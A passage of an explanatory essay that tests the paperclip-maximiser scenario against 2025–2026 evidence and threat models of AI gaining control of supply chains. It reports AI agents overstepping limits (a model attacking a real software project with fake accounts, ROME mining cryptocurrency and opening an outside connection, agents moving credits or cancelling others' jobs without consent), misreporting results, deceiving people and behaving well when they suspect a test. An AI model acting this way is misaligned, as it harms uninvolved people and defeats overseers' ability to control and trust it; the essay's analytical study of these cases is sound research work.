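Scores in the first two settings compare the value of the finished work with the best possible result. The clinic figures are for patients whose details arrived over several calls. They count cases in which the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the other one. In the last setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. Team members nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often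 ordered before the message arrived.

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a higher total could hide a loss for an individual user.

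The results support the idea that agents can serve their own users reasonably well and still produce a poor outcome for the group. They are much weaker evidence about economies. No agent had to pay for what it used, whereas a steel mill can use prices to judge roughly who wants the metal most, or at least who can afford it. The agents also didn't own anything or reinvest earnings, so none could grow like the steel companies. An agent that never starts its jobs also fails in a different way from the production web, which is dangerous because it produces too much of the wrong thing.

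Many of the failures were also easy to fix. With better instructions, the clinic team of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95% of cases across all scenarios, compared with 84% for the single agent. Adding a team leader improved the results for the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader won't always be available in systems that arise on their own, and the world's steel companies have no common leader. Copying the single agent would bring back the danger of one system controlling everything, in this case the mine, the mill, the ships and the factory.

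Agents built on the same model may cause trouble by making the same choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a traffic tip and warned them that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that two models shared capacity better when each of nine agents received a different number than when all nine received the same one. Steel mills run by copies of one model might all stop making nails in the same week. People would not necessarily lose out, though. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, Ezaki and colleagues found that the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because people took the road that the agents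 avoided.

### Corporations and data centres

People often compare corporations to paperclip maximisers, as Alexander does on Slate Star Codex, because a corporation already pursues a simple goal with superhuman resources. People want a company to make money without behaving unethically or harming bystanders, but whether it does so is much harder to measure than how much money it makes. Regulators add rules, and companies look for loopholes or try to capture the regulators. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

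The comparison fails for steel because a company, unlike a maximiser, stops when it runs out of customers. Companies also consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or stop working. Alexander worries about companies that have replaced those people with software. He mentions a real case in which two pricing programs got into an unintended loop and drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. However, the programs were only raising prices on a website, which doesn't require any steel.

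The AI industry's growth looks more like the steel example. AI companies sell access to their systems and spend much of the money on data centres, which need electricity, transformers, steel and land that others could have used. Better systems then bring in money for more data centres. Kulveit and colleagues imagine this continuing until almost all economic activity serves AI operations.

At present, however, people decide whether to build data centres, and they build them because they expect other people to pay for the results. Investors can stop lending, and a local council can refuse permission. A household that pays more for electricity because of a nearby data centre has lost out to other people's demand for AI, and people have long competed with each other for resources in this way. The household would be competing with AI systems instead if those systems placed the orders and most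 of their customers were other AI systems.

### Owners, customers and voters

In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), the economist Bob Murphy replied to Alexander that robots can't multiply out of control if people own the iron ore, because the robots need the owners' permission to use it. Alexander had himself argued that people should remain the shareholders of last resort, because people finance the first companies in any chain and those companies exist to sell to people. He thought a closed loop would form only by accident.

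A commenter asked Murphy why robots that were very good at providing goods and services couldn't earn enough to buy the land and raw materials. Murphy replied that people would have to choose to set such robots free. This reply holds if people make that choice once, knowing what it means. But a thousand mine owners could each sell their ore for a good price without any of them choosing the combined result.

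Owners may lose control even if they never sell. Christiano imagines investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable companies but rely on advisers who mislead them about what their money is doing. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of their descendants stayed rich, so the example is better evidence that people could lose relative power than that they could go hungry.

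Customers depend on wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of the economy's income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, people could remain customers only through the dividends or government support that Barnett mentions, and that support would depend on politics.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI-run companies control much of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues counter with the example of the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar income and so needs little from its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, takes the comparison too far by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those two countries suggest instead that a government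 can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil and still has one, so a government can keep listening to its citizens even when it no longer needs their taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies fight over new technology, and he expects major conflict over AI that could slow, reverse or redirect the process. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Neither side can show how strong the resistance would be. It would probably be strongest while employers still needed workers and a strike could still close the mill, or while a government could still take charge of the steel in an emergency.

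Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it. Suppose a law in the steel example reserved 80% of the world's steel for everyone else. It would cost the automated companies nothing for the first 15 years. In year 20 it would deny them more than half of the steel they wanted, and they would have a lot of money to spend on getting it repealed.

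## Whether AI systems pursue a task at other people's expense

A company that puts an AI system in charge of buying steel relies on it to understand many requirements that nobody wrote down. An order for wire doesn't include an instruction not to steal it, and a human purchasing manager wouldn't need one. Sceptics of the paperclip example think a capable system wouldn't need one either.

Their best argument is that a system must interpret vague requests correctly to run a supply chain. It can't charter a helicopter whenever a customer writes "as soon as possible", and it has to treat 9.8 tonnes as acceptable when a customer wants "about ten tonnes". A system that took "make paperclips" to mean "make paperclips at any cost" would presumably take other instructions just as literally, and its owners would remove it long before it ran a mill. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount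 of human writing, which is full of contracts, complaints, apologies and court cases. Heylighen's claim that such a model would never propose feeding people into the machines is a version of this argument.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds an objection much like Thorstad's, that power could be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it. For example, free wire would help any paperclip factory, but very few factory managers steal wire.

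The usual reply is that a system can understand a limit and still ignore it. Fraudsters, for example, break rules that they have to understand better than most people do. A language model learns about ordinary limits mainly from the text it is trained on, but its working habits also come from later training that rewards finished tasks. If breaking a limit helps to finish a task and the grader doesn't notice, this training can strengthen the habit of breaking it without changing what the model knows about it. The model would then answer correctly when asked about the limit but ignore it while working. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against the reading of the example in which the system misunderstands a careless order from its owners than against the reading in which training produces the wrong goal.

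### An attack on a real software project

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was a clear case of this split. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

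In the worst run, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It used several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. During the run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though the test's designers had invented them.

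If the model had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the attack, with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 statements. These suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing.

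With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model and asked it about the attack. After about four edits, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but this limit made no measurable difference to what it did.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements, the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Even three is alarming after such a plain instruction, but the drop suggests that the model responded very differently to a rule about the task than to a fact about someone else's interests. In the steel example, an order not to touch a hospital's coils might protect them most of the time, while a note that the hospital owns them might do little.

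The model also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that reach conclusions convenient for finishing the task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, since they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. A purchasing system with the same habit might decide, on similarly weak evidence, that a bridge contractor had probably cancelled its order.

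Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in the main comparison of seven models, all except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

The researchers then built 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to anyone outside the exercise, and the main reason given in its written reasoning when it did not try.

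| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
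| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the attack rate rose with each of OpenAI's three models. Neither trend is easy to interpret. The later Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because nothing seemed to be at stake. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because the attack was difficult, and a more capable model would find it easier.

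The findings come from one kind of task, with safeguards off, and rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues warn against dismissing a model's misconduct on the grounds that it said its surroundings were simulated. They cite OpenAI's finding that such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

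All of this conduct was aimed at the assigned task. The researchers think the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning was probably towards completing tasks. Anthropic, reviewing separate incidents with its own models, used "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. These incidents answer part of the common-sense objection, since they show that a system can know an ordinary limit and still break it, but they don't show a system that wants more of something without end.

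### The coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an episode involving ROME, the team's language model that writes and runs computer programs. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. But the violations kept recurring, and when the developers matched the alert times to the training records, each burst of unusual traffic coincided with ROME running code. Nothing in the model's assigned task explains this activity.

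The AI agent ROME used some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In the most striking instance, it also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the developers' control. It was not instructed to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The developers called the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during trial-and-error training. The phrase is puzzling because "instrumental" implies that the behaviours served a purpose, which a side effect doesn't.

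Whether the mining served a goal depends on what the agent could have done with the proceeds. Money is useful for almost anything, so theorists of instrumental convergence might expect a system to mine. But the coins would have helped ROME only if they went to an account it could later use, and the developers' report of the incident mentions no such account and no spending. Each task also ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which makes it harder to see how the agent could have saved anything for later.

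A more ordinary explanation is that ROME started mining through trial and error. In this kind of training, an agent tries many different actions, and the training strengthens those that lead to a reward. ROME had learned from a great deal of public code, including mining programs, and had access to powerful processors, so it may simply have produced a familiar program where it could run. If mining had raised its scores, it should have become more frequent as training went on, but the developers found that the violations came and went with no clear pattern.

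The outside connection is harder to explain this way, because a way around supervision would be useful for many goals. But programmers also set up such connections for routine reasons, so ROME could have been imitating them here too. Undirected exploration seems the more likely explanation for both the mining and the connection. Settling the question would require knowing where the coins were sent and whether ROME still mined when it could buy nothing with them.

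The processors' owners lost computing time either way. ROME reassigned equipment it already controlled, much as a system running a steel mill might send customers' rod to paperclip machines. Those customers would be no better off if the system had no particular reason to do so.

### Shops run by AI

Businesses run by AI are closer to a paperclip factory, because the system has money, suppliers and an instruction to make a profit, which has no natural stopping point. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, began with a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in *Project Vend*. The store lost money, and Anthropic later recalled that employees had goaded the model into selling things at a substantial loss, most memorably tungsten cubes.

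For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and gave the shopkeeper an AI manager named Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reported that the shop became profitable and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, but that the trial still exposed deep flaws in how such agents work on their own.

Andon Labs has since moved on to businesses that serve the public. In April 2026 it put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by mid-May Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

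Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed Mona's purchase of three thousand gloves to a limit on how much text it could process at once, which meant that it lost track of earlier orders. The bread orders support this explanation. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A system trying to accumulate as much stock as possible would consistently buy too much.

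Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an agent called Luna that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. In August 2026 Luna's decision to dismiss an employee made headlines as the first firing of a human by an AI manager. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and many human managers would have acted sooner. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna had issued repeated warnings before recommending dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

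The most recent account of the shop, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relays a September report from SFGate that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. It also describes an earlier AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

These trials were small, each was run only once, and much of what is known about them comes from news reports. People also did the physical work and could step in. The trials are therefore limited evidence against the idea that an open-ended instruction is enough to make a maximiser. The agents had a budget, a list of suppliers and an instruction to make a profit, with no upper limit. They gave stock away and forgot what they had bought. According to Pandey, they also had difficulty acting unless someone prompted them, whereas an agent that pursued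 profit the way the paperclip system pursues clips would be unlikely to wait for a prompt.

But the trials provide little evidence about how a better shopkeeper would treat other people, because none of the reports describes a shop that could have gained by taking a rival's delivery. Forgetfulness could also do more harm in a larger business. If a system forgot that it had ordered a 20,000-tonne cargo of wire rod and ordered another, it would leave a nail factory just as short as a system that wanted the rod for paperclips.

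### Tests built to look for the tendency

Anecdotes from shops and servers can't show how common a behaviour is. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks in six groups, covering evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to be aligned. A second AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of this sort of reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as positive. Despite the paper's title, none of the six groups is about acquiring materials or money.

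In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the tests to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many points in training. The theory suggests that the tendency should grow when training starts to reward a model for achieving an objective. One stage trained the model on preferred answers, and a later stage rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The share of positive answers was 25.0% before these two stages, rose to 46.1% early in the reward stage, and fell to 11.8% by the end of it.

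The drop from the first figure to the last is unlikely to be due to chance, since 13 of the 76 tasks had a positive answer only at the start and 3 only at the end. The figure for a larger version of the model also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. So rewarding a model for reaching an objective doesn't steadily increase such answers, at least when the objective is to solve mathematics problems that nobody else has a stake in. Training a system to run a profitable mill, where there is steel to take, might turn out differently.

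The percentages are not very reliable. When Alparslan and colleagues had another AI model rescore the answers, the two judges agreed on 69% of them on average, but on only 55% at the 46.1% peak, which is barely better than chance. The model also only wrote answers. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, a positive score shows only that a certain kind of reasoning appeared in the text, not that the model has a matching goal.

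A better test would let a model take something. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks on a simulated computer system, each with an official way to finish and a tempting shortcut. In two of the tasks, the shortcut resembles diverting another firm's steel on a small scale. In one, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model can cut back the services and ask for more money, or it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In the other, the model can meet a deadline by running a job under someone else's higher-priority account.

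The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, which implies a rate of roughly 17% for them, compared with 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases.

The researchers found that telling a model that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut would finish the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. This is consistent with a system that breaks rules when it can't finish a task otherwise, but mostly leaves other people's property alone when it can.

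That is somewhat reassuring, because a purchasing system with this disposition would buy wire legitimately while it was available. But it would become more likely to take other people's wire when the market ran short and they could least spare it. A large enough buyer might cause the shortage itself.

### Excess in one task or a lasting goal

The cases are better evidence of excess in single tasks than of a stable, open-ended goal. Mythos 5 intruded on other people's affairs to finish an exercise. The models in *Instrumental Choices* took shortcuts mostly when they needed them. ROME did something its task didn't need, but the developers' account doesn't connect it to any lasting aim. The shopkeepers pursued profit too weakly to count as maximisers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for another sign of an open-ended goal, sabotage of AI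 safety research, and confirmed no instance in four leading models.

This evidence doesn't rule out such a goal, because the tests usually end when the task does, and almost none of them would have revealed one. Until an order is complete, a system that takes wire to fill it behaves the same as one whose goal is to have wire. They would behave differently only afterwards, if they still had time, access and something within reach to take.

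An experiment could start there. Suppose a system has to fill an order for a million paperclips, which needs half a tonne of wire, in a simulated warehouse where a further 20 tonnes are reserved for a hospital. In some runs the system's own stock is slightly too small, so it can finish only by dipping into the hospital's. In others it has plenty, finishes the order and stays switched on for another simulated month with no new work. A third group of runs replaces the hospital's wire with tins of paint, which are no use for paperclips. Finally, the system gets an unrelated job, such as checking invoices, while the clip machines and the wire remain available. The three explanations predict different results:

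| What the system can take | Undirected exploration | Excess in one task | Lasting goal of making clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire it needs to finish the order | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Wire, after finishing the order | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
| Paint, after finishing the order | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Wire, during an unrelated job | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |

Two variants in *Instrumental Choices* come close to part of this. Both permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one, so comparing them isolates the effect of its usefulness. Neither includes the idle month. The system would also need a way to keep notes between jobs, or it might abandon the wire for the same reason Mona forgot the gloves.

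If training had produced the goal, the experimenters would not know what it was, so they would not know to put wire in the warehouse. They would have to offer things that help with nearly any goal, such as money and computing time, and repeat the test with many different orders. If the system kept gathering money whatever the order was, it would be hard to explain this as overzealousness in following orders.

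If a system took nothing after finishing its task in 300 independent runs, the true share of runs in which it would take something under those conditions is probably below 1%. If the share were 1%, the system would take nothing in all 300 runs only about one time in twenty.

The harder problem is that a system might recognise the warehouse as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues already can't tell how much of the later Claude models' good behaviour comes from recognising tests. A maximiser that expected to keep making paperclips long after the test would have a strong reason to leave the hospital's wire alone in a simulation and wait for a real chance to take it. The experiment could therefore reveal a lasting goal in a system that didn't suspect a test, but the better a system was at telling a simulated warehouse from a real one, the weaker the evidence from its good behaviour would be.

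## What access and control the system would need

Even if a system has a lasting goal of making paperclips, and left the hospital's wire alone only because it recognised a test, it would still have to obtain the steel outside the test. Someone would have to accept its orders, pay for the metal, load it and drive it away. Most versions of the example leave those people out.

In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Jeff Kaufman (2017) collected five published stories about AI going wrong, starting with Bostrom's paperclips, and asked whether anyone had a better one. He had never seen an example that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", and he found them all "kind of silly". He was fairly sure the paperclip story was never meant to be realistic. But he thought the lack of a good example did harm, because critics are much less willing to engage with a story when they see an obvious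 way people could prevent the disaster.

Two of Kaufman's examples show what such stories usually leave out, which is who carries out the machine's plan and why they cooperate. In a story by the blogger Tim Urban, engineers connect a handwriting machine to the internet for an hour. A month later everybody on earth drops dead, and the passage Kaufman quotes doesn't explain how the machine arranged it. In a story from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a drug company gives its algorithms more and more freedom, and they design a cancer preventative containing a delayed poison. People take the drug for years because it seems to work. The ending is just as far-fetched, but this story explains who cooperated and why.

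### Six assumptions

To redirect steel on a large scale, a system would need authority to issue orders, money or credit, people to carry out the orders, and machines that can replace those people. It would also need to operate across many firms and countries and make plans that still work when something unexpected happens. Some stages of the steel example need much less than others.

| What the system needs | Reassigning | Buying | Diverting | Building | Could superintelligence supply it? |
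|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to issue orders | Yes | Yes | Yes, over other firms' steel | Yes | No |
| Money or credit | No | Yes | A little | Yes | Partly |
| People who carry out orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Partly |
| Machines that replace them | No | No | No | Yes, if people refuse | Only the designs |
| Reach across firms and countries | No | Some | Yes | Yes | Partly |
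| Planning that survives surprises | Some | Some | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

A superintelligence would have to get authority from people, because authority depends on their willingness to follow orders. It might forge an order or talk someone into issuing one, but a forged order would fail once someone checked it. It could probably earn money by trading or selling software, though it would need a bank or exchange to hold the account. It could also hire people or persuade them to help, but they could later change their minds.

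Planning is the requirement a superintelligence would meet best, almost by definition, but intelligence alone can't reveal a fact that nobody has recorded, such as a crack inside a crane's bearing. Machines would be harder to obtain. A superintelligence might design an excellent repair robot in an afternoon, but an existing factory would have to build the first one.

### AI agents in purchasing and freight

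Companies already give AI agents money to spend. Shao's *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Amazon's cloud business began letting agents buy software on its marketplace, within a budget and rules that the customer sets. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to make more binding deals with suppliers than any human team could handle.

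The sums that AI purchasing agents can commit on their own are still modest. In an interview summarised in Bao's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, who runs a purchasing start-up called Lio, said that the agent at first suggests each move in a negotiation for a person to approve. As customers come to trust it, they let it make deals on its own, initially for thousands of dollars and later for hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in supplier contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is selling the product, so he may be describing it too favourably.

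Suppose wire rod costs $600 a tonne. An agent that could spend $300,000 at a time without a person's approval could buy 500 tonnes, enough for a billion paperclips, without visibly affecting the steel market. A 20,000-tonne cargo would cost $12 million, so the agent would need either forty $300,000 purchases or a person's approval.

Keil also estimates that about 80% of purchasing work happens outside the software that records orders. An $8,000 purchase of aluminium might involve 30 meetings, 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets. Lehman (2026) reports in *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* that most purchasing products instead automate the paperwork, such as raising orders, matching invoices and chasing approvals. The buyers, suppliers and founders whose views he collected disagreed about whether AI could automate even the paperwork.

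Freight companies have gone further. C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges transport for other businesses, says hundreds of its AI agents carry out millions of shipping tasks, including pricing, routing and invoicing. Its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, told Fortune (2026) that agents now track loads, schedule appointments and answer requests for quotes, which used to take hundreds of people. S&P Global (2025) described similar plans at other logistics firms, including WiseTech, whose software is the most widely used among global companies that organise freight.

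These agents mostly decide what other people's lorries should do. C.H. Robinson manages 37 million shipments a year for 83,000 customers and works with 450,000 carriers, an average of about 80 shipments per carrier. A system that controlled all of the company's agents could send many instructions, but hundreds of thousands of separate businesses would decide whether to follow them. Lorries also miss pickups for ordinary reasons, and in January 2026 the company introduced agents to trace missed pickups and work out how to keep the freight moving (C.H. Robinson, 2026).

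### Mills, docks and repairs

Rolling steel into wire rod already takes few people. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that a new rod mill at Donawitz in Austria needed 14 employees to make 500,000 tonnes a year, whereas a similar mill built in the 1960s might have needed as many as 1,000. That much rod would make a trillion paperclips weighing half a gram each. Fifty-five such mills, with fewer than 800 employees in total, could roll as much rod in a year as all countries exported in 2025.

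Automating the rolling line had made the mill less dependent on operators, but about 300 other people at Donawitz worked in supporting jobs such as shipping and moving materials around the site. The mill also depended on people outside the site to supply its electricity, spare parts and steel billets.

At container terminals in Rotterdam and Qingdao, driverless vehicles and automated cranes move boxes with few people nearby. Containers suit automation because they have standard sizes and standard corners for a crane to grip. But coils of wire rod often travel loose in a ship's hold rather than in containers, and crews have to pack and secure them so they don't shift at sea.

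Repair work is harder to automate than either, because each fault is a little different and may be awkward to reach. Mark Neyer, who worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, wrote in 2022 that getting a robot to unplug an optical cable and plug it back in reliably was "really, really hard". Data centres are clean, well lit and full of identical equipment, whereas a steelworks is hot and dusty, and much of its machinery may be decades old.

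AI has improved a lot since then, but mainly at work that people do on a computer. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) calls the best new model "almost" an artificial general intelligence. His definition covers most intellectual tasks that an expert can do with a computer, and explicitly excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people. A system that met this definition could plan the repair of a rolling line but would still need a human fitter to carry it out.

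### How reliable current systems are

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

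The percentage is the share of requirements that a model's work satisfied, and Epoch could safely hand over the task only at 100%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one failure from an October round of the same test. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A purchasing system with this weakness might send a lorry to the wrong gate and, when it came back empty, conclude that the supplier had run out of wire.

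Many companies can tolerate that sort of error because a person reviews the work and corrects it. A system secretly diverting steel couldn't ask anyone to check its plan, so it would need to be more reliable than a system doing the same job honestly.

However, the scores are rising quickly. In October the leading models scored only 65%, and Hong and colleagues had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. The test also measures office work at a research group, so it is indirect evidence about running a steel mill. A superintelligence would beat Epoch's employees at all of these tasks, so the results only show how far current models are from the system in the scenario.

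Scale would make even rare errors matter. Diverting a tenth of the world's steel would take about 8,600 cargoes a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going visibly wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of getting through a year without a single exposure would be

0.999^8,600 ≈ 0.00018

or about 1 in 5,500. The system would have to make far fewer mistakes than that, or be powerful enough to carry on after people caught it.

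### How control could spread beyond one company

Delegation is the easiest way for a system to gain control, because companies hand over the authority themselves. A system with delegated authority could reassign steel and, with a budget, buy it. One model could also gain authority at many companies if they used the same AI supplier. A mine, a mill and a shipping line might all run copies of it without any of their managers thinking of the copies as a single system. But the copies would have different instructions, and they would work together to make paperclips only if training had given all of them that goal.

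The system could buy steel or the companies that make it. At $600 a tonne, a tenth of the world's finished steel would cost about $103 billion before the purchase pushed up the price. Buying steelmakers would give the system control of their schedules, but it would have to act through people or companies, since software can't own shares in its own name. Governments can also limit a buyer's control. Nippon Steel took about 18 months and paid $15 billion to buy U.S. Steel, which makes less than 1% of the world's steel, and the American government kept a veto over some of the company's decisions.

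Persuasion would help where the system had neither authority nor enough money. In an MIT study described by PYMNTS, AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, partly because other agents walked away from the ruthless ones. Another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions. As more companies negotiate through AI, a system that wanted wire might more often have to persuade other software than people.

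Like Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive real people in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, according to RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026). The attempts caused no harm, so the test is better evidence that models will try to deceive people than that they are good at it.

Many people in the steel example, such as the crane driver, would follow the day's list without needing to be persuaded. But the system would need to be persuasive when a customer rang to ask where the coils were.

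A system could gain access that nobody had granted it by breaking into computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the test had a misconfiguration.

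An office network holds orders, invoices and emails about steel. A system that falsified these records might send a shipment to the wrong place, but the buyers would still know what they had ordered. Many people would know if Keil is right about how much purchasing happens in meetings and messages.

An intruder could stop a steel mill far more easily than run one. Stopping it would leave customers without steel but wouldn't produce any paperclips. Running it means keeping red-hot metal moving at the right temperature and speed while parts wear out and deliveries arrive late. Many plants separate the computers that control machinery from office computers, and some safety devices work without a computer. If a rod jumps off the rolling line, somebody has to cut the tangled metal away before production can restart.

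There is less evidence about how well models could handle industrial controls. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported earlier in 2026 that no model had yet completed the institute's separate simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and Mythos had both failed at the office-network steps that came first, so the test showed little about how they would have handled the controls. Newer models may well get past those steps.

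### Whether the system would damage what it depends on

A system that needs mills, power stations and repair crews has a reason not to harm them. Neyer makes this argument in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), against Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which the agent knows everything relevant and never breaks down. He points out that a real system would run on chips and power supplies that can fail at any time, and that it wouldn't fully understand where the replacements came from. If it took resources from the wrong place, it could destroy itself by accident, so it might be "extremely gentle" and look after the people around it.

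He adds that people need little power, repair themselves and can do almost any kind of manual work. They also already operate a worldwide supply chain, so a system that replaced them would take a serious risk to get a workforce and supply chain it already had.

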